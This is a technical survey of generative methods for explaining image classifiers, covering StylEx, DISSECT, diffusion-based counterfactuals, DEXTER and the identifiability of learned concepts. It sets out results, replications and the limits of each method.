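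The flip rate for cats and dogs is only 25%. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the large visual differences between the two animals, and report that editing 40 coordinates changes the prediction for 94% of the images. This suggests that the classifier's evidence is spread over many features, or that StyleSpace splits it into many coordinates. Either way, a list of 40 edits is a much less useful explanation of a "dog" prediction than a list of three.

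An entangled coordinate could score very well, so the flip rate doesn't reveal whether each edit changes only one recognisable thing.

### Can people tell the coordinates apart?

Lang and colleagues therefore tested whether people could recognize the coordinates. Participants saw two animations of one coordinate changing and picked which of two other animations showed the same coordinate. Guessing would be right half the time. The test used the top six coordinates from each method.

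| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' selection | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% |
| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% |

In the user study, StylEx's coordinates for faces and animals were clearly easier to recognise than those selected by Wu and colleagues' method, while for leaves the two sets were equally easy to recognise. But editing the leaf coordinates that their method selected changed the prediction for only 14.6% of the images. People can easily recognise a change that barely affects the classifier, so evaluating the coordinates requires both the user study and the flip rates.

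A different group of participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. This part covered only faces, cats and dogs, which are familiar to laypeople. Everyone used "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. All but one of StylEx's coordinates had a word that appeared in every description, compared with fewer than half of the coordinates from Wu and colleagues' method.

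Neither test included retinal images, although they had the highest flip rate. Medical experts would have to judge whether those edits look like real signs of disease. The tests also measure whether people can recognise a change, which is easier than using it to predict what the classifier will do.

### What replications confirmed

Most of the evidence comes from the original team, and outsiders have been able to check only part of it. Lang and colleagues released the AttFind code and one trained model, for perceived age, but couldn't release the training code because it depended on internal software.

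Van de Geijn and colleagues rebuilt the model in another programming framework, loaded the original weights and ran AttFind on 250 faces. They got the same top four coordinates as the original paper: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses, and dark or white hair. This confirms that AttFind gives the same result with the same generator, but it doesn't show whether a newly trained generator would produce the same four coordinates.

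They also repeated both user studies, with 30 people in each. Participants picked the matching animation 94% of the time for perceived gender and 97.8% for perceived age, close to the original results. For eight of the ten coordinates in the description task, at least 70% of people used the same word. The two exceptions were changes to the teeth and to the brightness of the skin, for which only 30% and 37% of participants used the most common word.

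Van de Geijn and colleagues had less success training StylEx from scratch. They used handwritten 8s and 9s at 32 × 32 pixels to save time, but training was unstable and sometimes got stuck. One run that converged used a classifier that always output "8", so the classifier contributed nothing to the training. They therefore could not test whether StylEx's main addition to earlier work, involving the classifier in training, produces better coordinates.

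Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) published a replication under the same title. They wrote their own training code and trained models on three datasets at 64 × 64 pixels. Their 54-person user study and their flip rates generally supported the original claims, although participants could identify the coordinates only "to a certain degree". They caution that their lower resolution and poorer image quality prevent a direct comparison.

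Van der Vleuten and colleagues also measured how realistic the edited images were, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which rises as the statistics of generated images move away from those of real ones. The distance grew with the number of coordinates they edited. When an explanation combines many edits, such as the 40 needed for most cats and dogs, part of the change in the classifier's output may therefore be a response to an unrealistic picture.

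### The cost of a new generator

Lang and colleagues told van de Geijn's team that training StylEx took about a week on eight GPUs. A user has to repeat the training for each new kind of image and each new classifier, because the conditioning and the classifier loss tie the generator to one classifier. If developers retrain a classifier to remove a spurious feature an auditor found, checking the new version properly requires training a new generator.

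This rules out saving time with a ready-made generator, as Song, Shyn and Kim (2023) note in *Img2Tab*. The flip rates for faces suggest a possible exception, since AttFind did almost as well with an ordinary StyleGAN2. But the ordinary generator failed completely for retinas, and a user can't tell in advance whether it will work.

*Img2Tab* avoids the problem by building a new classifier that takes StyleGAN coordinates as its input. A user can see which coordinates matter and remove unwanted ones before training. This produces a more transparent classifier, but the method doesn't explain an existing one.

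A StylEx generator also needs a fairly narrow domain. StylEx worked on two hundred species of bird because all the pictures show birds. *Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) reports that researchers usually trained GANs on a single category of image to get good quality, so the GANs were unsuitable for classifiers with many different classes. StyleGAN-XL, a later model, can generate all 1,000 ImageNet classes from one latent space.

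Wehrheim and colleagues connect this ready-made generator to a classifier with a linear regression. They generate 5,000 images per class, record the activations in the classifier's penultimate layer, and fit a linear map from these activations back to the generator's vectors $w$. They can then change one activation and look at the resulting image. Fitting the regression takes little compute and leaves both networks unchanged. However, the method needs access to the classifier's activations, and because the generator was trained without the classifier, it may be unable to produce some of the details that the classifier uses.

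More recent methods replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) criticises StylEx for requiring a new GAN for each classifier and for finding only a limited range of properties. It uses a vision-language model and a text-to-image diffusion model instead. Unlike StylEx, this approach tends to find properties that the vision-language model can put into words.

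*DifCluE* (2025) uses a diffusion model that can also encode images. The paper tests its explanations on a class made by mixing two known groups of faces, people with blonde hair and people with a fringe, so the right answer is known in advance. This was not true of any classifier in StylEx's experiments.

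## How do other generative methods separate several reasons for the same decision?

A classifier can give the same answer for several reasons. A melanoma classifier, for example, might respond to a jagged border in one photograph and to a surgical marking in another. StylEx searches for these reasons after training the generator, by testing its coordinates one at a time. Some other methods train the generator to separate the reasons, while others search the latent space of a trained generator for one reason at a time.

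### One path from "no" to "yes"

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) turn a photograph into a series of versions to which the classifier gives steadily higher or lower probabilities. For a face, the series might run from a straight mouth to a broad smile.

The method divides the range of probabilities into bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1. An encoder $E$ turns the photograph $x$ into a vector, and a GAN's generator receives this vector together with the number of the desired bin:

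$$x_\delta = G\big(E(x),\, c(x, \delta)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the desired change in probability and $c(x,\delta)$ is the bin that contains $f(x) + \delta$. If the classifier gives a face a 0.25 probability of "smiling" and the user asks for $\delta = 0.6$, the generator should produce a version that scores about 0.85.

An adversarial loss keeps the images realistic, and a KL divergence penalises the generator when the classifier's output on $x_\delta$ differs from the requested value. Two further losses preserve the rest of the image by training the generator to return the original when no change is requested and to recover it when a change is reversed. The method needs the classifier's outputs and their gradients with respect to the image.

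Singla and colleagues explained a chest X-ray classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The heart grew in the generated images as the requested probability rose, although nobody had specified that heart size mattered. But the generator had trouble preserving fine details such as the shape of the collarbones, and a doctor could mistake those accidental changes for part of the explanation.

The generator produces only one image for each photograph and target, so it can miss one of the classifier's reasons for a decision. Suppose the classifier outputs "yes" when an object is red or the floor is cyan. Recolouring either one gives the requested probability, so the generator needs to learn only one of these changes, and the user never finds out about the other. The path can also mix two properties, as happened in a test with a deliberately biased classifier.

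Singla and colleagues trained one smile classifier on photographs in which every smiling face was male, and another on photographs balanced by gender. A separate classifier then judged the gender of the generated faces. When the explanation removed a smile, the judged gender changed in 35% of cases for the biased classifier and 8% for the balanced one. When it added a smile, the rates were 12% and 7%. The difference reveals the bias, but only if both classifiers are available to compare. The researchers also warn that a GAN trained on biased data reproduces the bias, so the classifier may not be the only cause of the gender changes.

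People who saw the series for the biased classifier had to say whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing, and they chose "smile and gender" only 12.5% of the time. The paper counts "smile" as the correct answer, so the 87.5% accuracy it reports for this task is the share of answers that did *not* mention the bias. Viewers may have missed the bias because gender changed visibly in only a minority of the images. An auditor who looked at a few of these series would probably conclude that the classifier detects only smiles.

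### A separate control for each reason

*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends Progressive Exaggeration by giving the generator one more input, the index $k$ of a concept. The generator's output $G(x, \alpha, k)$ is a version of image $x$ with concept $k$ changed so that the classifier should give it the probability $\alpha$. For a harmless skin lesion, $G(x, 0.9, 1)$ might show a jagged border, and $G(x, 0.9, 2)$ might show a surgical marking beside the lesion. The user chooses the number of concepts, $K$, in advance.

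Write $\bar{x}_k$ for the edited image $G(x, \alpha, k)$. The classifier loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\alpha \log f(\bar{x}_k) - (1 - \alpha)\log\big(1 - f(\bar{x}_k)\big),$$

which is smallest when the classifier's output $f(\bar{x}_k)$ equals $\alpha$. The reconstruction and reversal losses carry over from Progressive Exaggeration and now apply to every concept:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \big\|x - G(x, f(x), k)\big\|_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathbb{E}_\alpha \big\|x - G(\bar{x}_k, f(x), k)\big\|_1 .$$

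These terms and an adversarial loss make each control realistic, reversible and influential. But all $K$ controls could make the same change, such as turning the floor cyan, without raising any of these losses.

DISSECT therefore adds a *disentangler*, a network $R$ that receives a before-and-after pair of images and predicts which concept the generator changed. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \mathrm{CE}\big(k, R(x, \bar{x}_k)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(k, R(\bar{x}_k, \tilde{x}_k)\big),$$

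where $\tilde{x}_k$ is the image after the generator has reversed the change, and CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that $R$ gives to the right concept. Training adjusts both $R$ and the generator to lower this loss. If two controls make identical changes, $R$ can only guess, and the average loss cannot fall below $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$. If one control recolours the object and the other recolours the floor, $R$ can recognise every change and the loss can approach 0.

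Like the earlier search for recognisable GAN directions, DISSECT uses a second network to identify changes, but it also requires each control to change the classifier's output.

However, two controls that $R$ can distinguish may still change the decision for the same reason. For example, both could satisfy the classifier loss by turning the floor cyan, while the second also darkens the wall slightly, which is enough for $R$ to distinguish them. A single control can also change two concepts at once, because $R$ only has to recognise the combination. The disentangler makes duplicates less likely but doesn't guarantee one concept per control.

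### Three tests with planted criteria

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested DISSECT on classifiers for which they knew the right answer or had good reason to expect it. Their closest comparison was a modified version of Progressive Exaggeration that also received a concept number but had no disentangler.

The first test used 3D Shapes, a collection of 480,000 computer-generated scenes in which six properties vary. A classifier learned to answer "yes" if the object was red or the floor was cyan. The modified baseline's two controls both learned the same change, while one of DISSECT's controls turned the floor cyan and the other turned the object red. The two reasons are easiest to see when the answer goes from "no" to "yes", because either colour is enough. If a scene already has a red object and a cyan floor, both colours have to change before the classifier answers "no", so changing only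 one leaves the answer at "yes".

For the second test, the researchers created SynthDerm, a dataset of more than 2,600 artificial skin lesions. A lesion counted as melanoma if it was asymmetrical, jagged, unevenly coloured or large. Surgical markings appeared more often beside melanomas, as they do in real clinical photographs, but were not part of the definition. DISSECT found controls for asymmetry, jagged borders, uneven colour and surgical markings. The baseline found a single change that only vaguely resembled any of them.

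The third test used photographs from CelebA. The researchers selected training images so that every smiling face had blond hair or a fringe, while every unsmiling face had dark hair and no fringe. They trained a smile classifier on these images and gave DISSECT two controls. One mostly turned the hair blond, and the other tried to add a fringe without changing the hair colour. The baseline's two controls again made the same change as each other.

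After finishing the generator, Ghandeharioun and colleagues measured how distinct the controls were by training another network to identify which control had produced each edited image.

| Test | Planted criteria | Accuracy, modified baseline | Accuracy, DISSECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | Red object, cyan floor | 45.3% | 100% |
| SynthDerm | Signs of melanoma, surgical markings | 85.1% | 96.0% |
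| CelebA | Blond hair, fringe | 18.7% | 95.0% |

The baseline's accuracy of 85.1% on SynthDerm overstates how well it did. The network correctly identified only 0.7% of the baseline's changes, compared with 74.6% of DISSECT's. Another method also reached 85.1% without a single correct identification, so a network could apparently get that score by hardly ever naming a concept.

The disentangler is also trained for something close to distinctness, so a high score partly confirms that the training worked. The score doesn't measure whether the concepts influence the classifier's decision. On 3D Shapes, a VAE designed to separate factors also scored 100%, but the classifier's output was "no" for every image that the VAE had generated to be a "yes". The evidence for DISSECT is stronger because its images also changed the classifier's output as intended. On CelebA, 99.2% of them fell on the requested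 side of the decision.

The evaluation had no human participants. The researchers looked at the images themselves and recognised the criteria they had planted, which is easier than naming unknown criteria. They acknowledge that studies with people would strengthen the findings, and that DISSECT may miss biases and may find concepts that aren't meaningful.

The researchers also knew how many concepts to ask for, which a real auditor wouldn't. On 3D Shapes and CelebA, they planted two criteria and asked for two concepts. If a classifier uses five criteria, an auditor who asks for two concepts will miss at least three criteria or get mixtures. Asking for five when the classifier uses two makes duplicates more likely, such as the one with a slightly darker wall.

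### Searching a finished generator for one bias at a time

DISSECT has to train a new generator for each classifier. *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (Li and Xu, 2021) leaves both the classifier and the generator unchanged, and searches the generator's latent space for a single *biased attribute*, a property that affects the prediction but is not the one the classifier is supposed to predict. For a classifier of perceived gender, this might be hair length.

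They represent the attribute as a hyperplane, a flat boundary in latent space with short hair on one side and long hair on the other. The vector $w$ perpendicular to the boundary is the direction in which hair grows. The method starts from a random latent vector, takes a series of steps along $w$, generates an image at each step and records the classifier's predictions $p_1, \dots, p_N$. It then adjusts the hyperplane by gradient descent to minimise the *total variation loss*:

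$$\mathcal{L}_V = -\log\left(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |p_{i+1} - p_i|\right).$$

Predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 change by 0.35 per step on average, which gives a loss of about 1.05. Predictions of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 give a loss of about 4.6.

The formula uses absolute changes, so it can detect properties that AttFind discards because they raise the average score in both directions. For example, predictions of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 give a low loss because the output changes by 0.6 at each step. For the same reason, the search can detect the properties that matter to the exclusive-or classifier.

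Changing a person's gender is the easiest way to change a gender classifier's output, but it reveals nothing about bias. Li and Xu therefore penalize overlap between $w$ and the direction of the property the classifier is meant to predict. The user can also list known biases for the penalty to cover. Finding the directions to avoid requires labelled examples, but the user doesn't have to specify the biases that the method discovers.

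The penalty can push the search away from a bias that is tied to the target. If long hair and female faces lie in similar directions of the latent space, avoiding one partly means avoiding the other. Li and Xu reply that the penalty is soft, so it allows some overlap, and that a less entangled latent space reduces the problem. For example, they found hair length in StyleGAN's intermediate space $w$ but not in its original space $z$.

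Their largest experiment covered 480 combinations of target, planted bias and generator on two datasets of simple objects. They measured success by the absolute cosine between the discovered direction and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means they are perpendicular. The averages for the two datasets were 0.23 and 0.17, while a random direction in the ten-dimensional latent space would average about 0.26. The cosines therefore give no sign that the search found the planted bias better than chance. The search did clearly avoid the target, with average absolute cosines of 0.10 and 0.13.

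Cosines may understate the result, because two directions that are far apart can produce almost the same images if the generator hardly uses some of its ten coordinates. In Li and Xu's examples, the right property does change, as when a car turns into a plane, but these are individual examples from hundreds of settings.

For faces, the latent space had 512 dimensions, so a random direction would score about 0.035. Three of the four settings scored between 0.05 and 0.07, and the fourth scored 0.28. The correct answer was an estimate, because nobody knows for certain what biases a classifier has learned from real photographs.

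Li and Xu also asked ten people to name what was changing in the generated series. In one setting, where the search had to avoid age, glasses, pose and smiling, 68% of the names were baldness or hair length. With a competing method, people mostly saw pose, which was on the list to avoid, or could not tell. In another setting, however, the most common answer for Li and Xu's method was age, which was also on the list. On classifiers of objects and scenes, most people agreed on properties that an auditor might not have thought to test, such as the shade of a cat's fur or the number of beds in a bedroom.

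The search returns one direction per run, which Li and Xu call a limitation because several biases can affect the same prediction. That direction may also combine more than one attribute. In one series of images, lighting and beard changed together, and Li and Xu suggest adding beard to the list of known attributes. That would work if the auditor had noticed the beard and had labelled examples of it.

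### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

The diffusion models that have taken the GAN's place in more recent work learn from images with different amounts of added noise,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ grows. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

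A classifier can steer this process. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t),$$

where the gradients are with respect to the image. The first term on the right points towards realistic images and comes from the diffusion model. The second points towards images that the classifier would label $y$. *Classifier guidance* combines them by changing the predicted noise to

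$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

To edit a photograph, a program adds noise only up to an intermediate step, then removes it while guiding the image towards the other class. More noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original.

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write that the main difficulty is that the classifier has to judge noisy images, which ordinary classifiers do badly. Training a second classifier on noisy images would solve this problem, but the edits would then follow the second classifier's criteria. An earlier method, DiME, estimates the clean image at every step and uses that estimate as the classifier's input. According to Oueslati and colleagues, this takes around 1,800 steps for one counterfactual image.

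*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) gets the estimate more cheaply. It runs the diffusion process on a compressed version $z$ of the image and obtains the estimate by rearranging the noise equation:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \mathcal{D}\left(\frac{z_t - \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder that turns the compressed version back into an image, and $\alpha_t$ plays the role of $\bar{\alpha}_t$ above. The estimate is poor while there is still a lot of noise. If $\alpha_t = 0.04$, an error of 0.2 in the predicted noise shifts the estimate of $z$ by about 1. If $\alpha_t = 0.64$, the same error shifts it by only 0.15. The classifier's advice is thus least reliable in the early steps, which determine the broad layout of the picture.

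The method also compares the classifier's gradient with the direction in which the diffusion model would move on its own for the target class, and sets the gradient to zero wherever the two differ too much. This should suppress adversarial changes that mean nothing to people, but it could also suppress an unusual criterion that the classifier really uses. For example, if the classifier relies on surgical ink to identify melanoma but the diffusion model doesn't associate the two, the filter may remove the part of the gradient that would have added ink to the image.

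*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) also uses classifier gradients to guide a large pretrained generator, so it doesn't have to train a generator for each classifier, unlike StylEx and DISSECT. But both diffusion methods output an edited picture rather than concepts, and a viewer has to recognise what changed. If a lesion's border has become jagged and its colour uneven, the picture doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough to alter the decision. DISSECT tried to remove this same weakness from Progressive Exaggeration.

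### From edited images to shared concepts

One way to separate the reasons is to generate many counterfactual images and look for changes that recur. Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Counterfactual Trajectories with Latent Diffusion Models for Concept Discovery*, use a classifier to guide a diffusion model along trajectories from an image towards a counterfactual version, and look for concepts that hold across many images. They don't specify the concepts in advance, because a medical classifier might rely on signs of disease that doctors don't yet know about and so could not list.

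A year later, Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*, which uses clustering to find concept directions for each class. They contrast this method with CoLa-DCE, a diffusion method that uses concepts to guide edits to individual images but doesn't extract concepts that apply across images.

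A small example shows why clustering can separate reasons that averaging would mix. Suppose the first coordinate of a latent space controls how jagged a lesion's border is, and the second controls surgical ink. For four harmless lesions, the differences between the counterfactual and the original are

$$(2.0,\ 0.0), \quad (1.8,\ 0.2), \quad (0.0,\ 1.9), \quad (0.2,\ 2.1).$$

The average difference is $(1.0, 1.05)$, which combines jaggedness and ink. Two clusters have averages of $(1.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 2.0)$, each close to a single concept.

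This only works if the guided edits change different features in different images. If guidance changes the border and adds ink in every picture, all the differences lie near $(1, 1)$ and clustering finds one mixed concept. If guidance always changes only the border because that changes the score fastest, the differences never include the ink. Progressive Exaggeration had both problems, and collecting more images from the same guided process doesn't necessarily solve either.

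### Concepts chosen beforehand, and concepts written as words

Oueslati and colleagues' method, C-VCE, separates reasons by having a person define them as concepts first. It places a *concept bottleneck* inside the diffusion model's network. This layer predicts a fixed list of concepts, and the model predicts the class from them. A user can switch a concept on or off, and the model redraws the relevant part of the image.

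C-VCE therefore needs a supplied list of concepts and training examples labelled with them. Each concept has its own named switch, so nobody has to guess what a control means. But C-VCE cannot reveal a criterion that is missing from the list. The classifier is also part of the model, so C-VCE explains that built-in classifier and not one that has already been trained elsewhere.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) expresses the concepts it discovers in words from the start. BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, fills in the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a ___ with ___". Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generates an image from the completed sentence, and the classifier scores the image. The loss is $-\log n$, where $n$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the class being explained. The gradient of the loss flows back through the classifier,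 the image generator and the chosen words to trainable vectors that influence BERT's choices. The weights of all three networks stay fixed.

In early experiments, the gradient was too weak by the time it reached those vectors, so the researchers added a more direct signal. For each blank, the program keeps the word with the best average result so far and trains the vectors to make BERT predict it. Using the average prevents a word from being selected because of one unusually good result. Finally, a vision-language model uses captions of the successful pictures to write a report on what the classifier seems to use and what biases it may have.

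DEXTER needs no photographs, which helps an auditor who has the classifier but not its training data. It needs gradients, though, so query-only access isn't enough.

Filling several blanks with different words partly separates the reasons, but a single word can add several things to a picture. If "beach" raises the score for some species of bird, the pictures will probably contain sand, water and a bright sky. DEXTER doesn't produce before-and-after pairs in which only one thing changes, so its pictures don't show which of the three the classifier responds to. The written report may still present one of them as the definite reason.

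The vocabulary also restricts what DEXTER can discover, since each word must be in the vocabularies of both BERT and Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER with DiffExplainer, an earlier method whose optimised prompts don't have to consist of real words. They asked 100 people to judge how each method's pictures resembled the image regions that a heatmap had marked as important to the classifier. Participants favoured DEXTER for similarity in meaning and context, and DiffExplainer for similarity in shape, texture and colour. Restricting the prompts to real words may make the explanations easier to read but leave out visual details that have no convenient name.

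## Is there a single correct set of concepts to recover?

A person can tell a jagged border from surgical ink, but an algorithm without concept labels needs some other basis for separating them. Concepts are identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions allow only one set of them, apart from the order in which the method lists them and the scale on which it measures them. Without assumptions, they aren't identifiable, however many photographs the algorithm processes.

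### Two generators that make the same photographs

Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one underlying factor of the images changes only one number in the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee such a representation from images alone.

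Suppose that pupil size $z_1$ and ear length $z_2$ vary independently in photographs of dogs, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both $u_1$ and $u_2$ are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the variance of $z_2$ minus half the variance of $z_1$, which is 0, so they are also independent. The pair $(u_1, u_2)$ therefore has the same distribution as $(z_1, z_2)$.

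Suppose one generator draws dogs from $z$, and another takes $u$, converts it back to $z$ and draws the same dog. In the first, one coordinate controls pupil size and another controls ear length. In the second, raising $u_1$ by 1 raises both pupil size and ear length by 0.71. Because the two generators produce the same photographs equally often, no collection of photographs can show which one has the right coordinates.

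The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Infinitely many invertible functions $f$ leave this distribution unchanged while satisfying

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0$$

almost everywhere for every $i$ and $j$, so that each new slider depends on every old factor. Normal distributions make this easy to see, but they aren't essential. We can stretch the scale of any continuous factor until it becomes normal, rotate, and then undo the stretching.

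Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice, since real images may have structure that a method can exploit, but the method's assumptions have to match that structure. They also trained more than 12,000 VAEs of six kinds on seven datasets with known factors, using 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the kind of VAE, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree. An auditor who trains a VAE twice and gets two different sets of sliders therefore can't expect to tell from the images alone which set is better.

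### The same freedom in activations

Methods that factorise activations face the same problem. If $A = UV^{\top}$, then for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$A = UV^{\top} = (UR)(R^{-1}V^{\top}).$$

The new concepts are mixtures of the old ones, and the new amounts compensate exactly. In the earlier example with zebra stripes and grass, the matrix

$$R = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

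turns the NMF solution into the SVD solution, which agrees with the classifier's output just as well.

A structural assumption helps by ruling out some choices of $R$.

| Assumption | Mixtures that still fit | When only order and scale remain open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible $R$ | Never |
| Concepts at right angles, with length 1 | Any rotation or reflection | If the amounts are also uncorrelated and have unequal variances |
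| No negative numbers | Any $R$ that keeps both matrices non-negative | If there are enough zeros in the right places |
| Independent amounts | Any rotation of equally scaled normal amounts | If at most one amount is normal |
| Sparse amounts | Any $R$ that leaves the amounts as sparse | If the zeros and the concepts meet further conditions |

Non-negativity gave a unique answer for the zebra because one crop contained only stripes and another only grass. Suppose instead that the first crop contains 2 units of stripes and 0.5 of grass, the second contains 0.5 and 2, and the third contains 1 and 1. We can replace "stripes" with "stripes plus a quarter as much grass", and "grass" with "grass plus a quarter as much stripes". The amounts become $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(0.8, 0.8)$. None of them is negative, and the activations are the same. If the zebras in a classifier's images always stand in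 some grass, NMF can't determine how much of the grass belongs to the concept of stripes.

Sparsity alone doesn't determine the concepts in the original example either. Describing the three crops by their amounts of stripes and grass takes four non-zero numbers. Using "stripes" and "stripes in grass" as the concepts also takes four, because the grass crop equals two units of "stripes in grass" minus two units of "stripes". We also need non-negativity to rule out this second pair of concepts.

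Sparse autoencoders usually have more concepts than the layer has dimensions, so even a fixed dictionary may describe one activation in several ways. With the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, for example, the point $(2,1)$ is two units of the first plus one of the second, or one unit of the first plus one of the third. A condition on the *spark* of the dictionary $D$, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, rules out such cases. As *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains, a description that uses at most $m$ concepts is unique if

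$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2m.$$

If two such descriptions existed, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2m$ directions that adds up to zero, which the condition rules out. The three directions above have a spark of 3, so descriptions with one concept are unique but descriptions with two need not be.

This result takes the dictionary as given, and learning the dictionary is harder. *BLISS* (2026) gives conditions on the sparse amounts that make the dictionary unique up to order and scale, but they apply when the concepts are linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more concepts than the layer has dimensions. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers have little understanding of whether real sparse autoencoders learn dictionaries that allow unique descriptions, and the usual encoder is probably too simple to find those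 descriptions even if they do.

### Independent concepts, and concepts that change different pixels

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022), Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues worked out conditions for concepts in a trained network. They assume that the activations $e$ are an invertible linear mixture of the true factors $z$, so that $e = Dz$. A method succeeds if it finds a matrix $M$ of concept directions for which

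$$Me = PSz,$$

where $P$ changes only the order and $S$ only the scale (including the sign).

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the activations vary independently. It recovers the true factors if they are independent and at most one is normally distributed. For example, if two independent factors each equal 1 or $-1$, their difference must be 0 whenever their sum is 2. The sum and difference are therefore not independent, so ICA does not return them. If the two factors were normal with equal variance, their sum and difference would also be independent, and ICA could not distinguish them from the true factors, as in the example of the rotated pupils and ears.

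Concepts in photographs are often correlated, though. Leemann and colleagues describe a ResNet50 that classified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern, apparently because most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. ICA is not guaranteed to separate darkness from lanterns if the two tend to occur together.

Their alternative uses the way factors change an image, and needs no assumption about how often the factors occur together. Let $J_g$ be the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every factor. The factors have *disjoint mechanisms* if each pixel responds to at most one of them, which makes

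$$|J_g|^{\top}|J_g|$$

a diagonal matrix, where the bars mean that we drop the minus signs. A factor may affect different pixels in different images.

An auditor sees only the network $f$, so Leemann and colleagues also assume that the output of $f$ doesn't respond to any change to the image that the factors couldn't produce. Under these conditions, the auditor can recover the concepts by finding an invertible $M$ for which the rows of $MJ_f$, the gradients of the concepts with respect to the pixels, involve different pixels.

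Suppose an image has one pixel for a bird's wing and one for its leg, and the network computes wing plus leg and wing minus leg. The gradients are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so both mixtures depend on both pixels. Only the wing and leg directions depend on separate pixels, even if the two pixels' colours are strongly correlated.

The second criterion, *independent mechanisms*, is looser. It allows two factors to change the same pixels as long as the columns of $J_g$ are at right angles, so that $J_g^{\top}J_g$ is diagonal. A bar's width and position can meet this condition. But the wrong gradients in the bird example, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, are also at right angles. The theorem therefore requires a second image in which the factors' relative strength differs. If the leg factor changes its pixel twice as strongly there, the gradients of the two mixtures become $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$, which are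 not at right angles, so the criterion rules the mixtures out.

Leemann and colleagues first tried both methods on two artificial datasets. In one, the factors changed different pixels but their relative strength was the same in every image, so only the disjoint-mechanisms method should work. In the other, a single bar changed in colour, width and position. These factors affected the same pixels and their relative strength varied, so only the independent-mechanisms method should work. The results matched both predictions. They then used Shapes3D, the dataset of simple scenes that DISSECT also used, and made two properties correlate. They measured recovery on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each concept matches exactly one true factor. The disjoint-mechanisms method, applied to the latent spaces of four kinds of VAE, scored higher than the VAE's own coordinates, PCA and ICA in 11 of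 12 settings.

They also trained a classifier with eight classes, each defined by a combination of four properties, and searched its six-dimensional activation space. The correlation in the table is between floor colour and background colour.

| Method | No correlation | Moderate correlation | Strong correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own axes | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.238 |
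| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.409 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.435 |
| Independent mechanisms | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.295 |

ICA was clearly the best method without correlation, and disjoint mechanisms had a small lead with correlation. All scores with correlation were below 0.45, though a perfect score is usually impossible because networks don't encode the factors exactly linearly. An auditor wouldn't know which of these two cases applied to their classifier.

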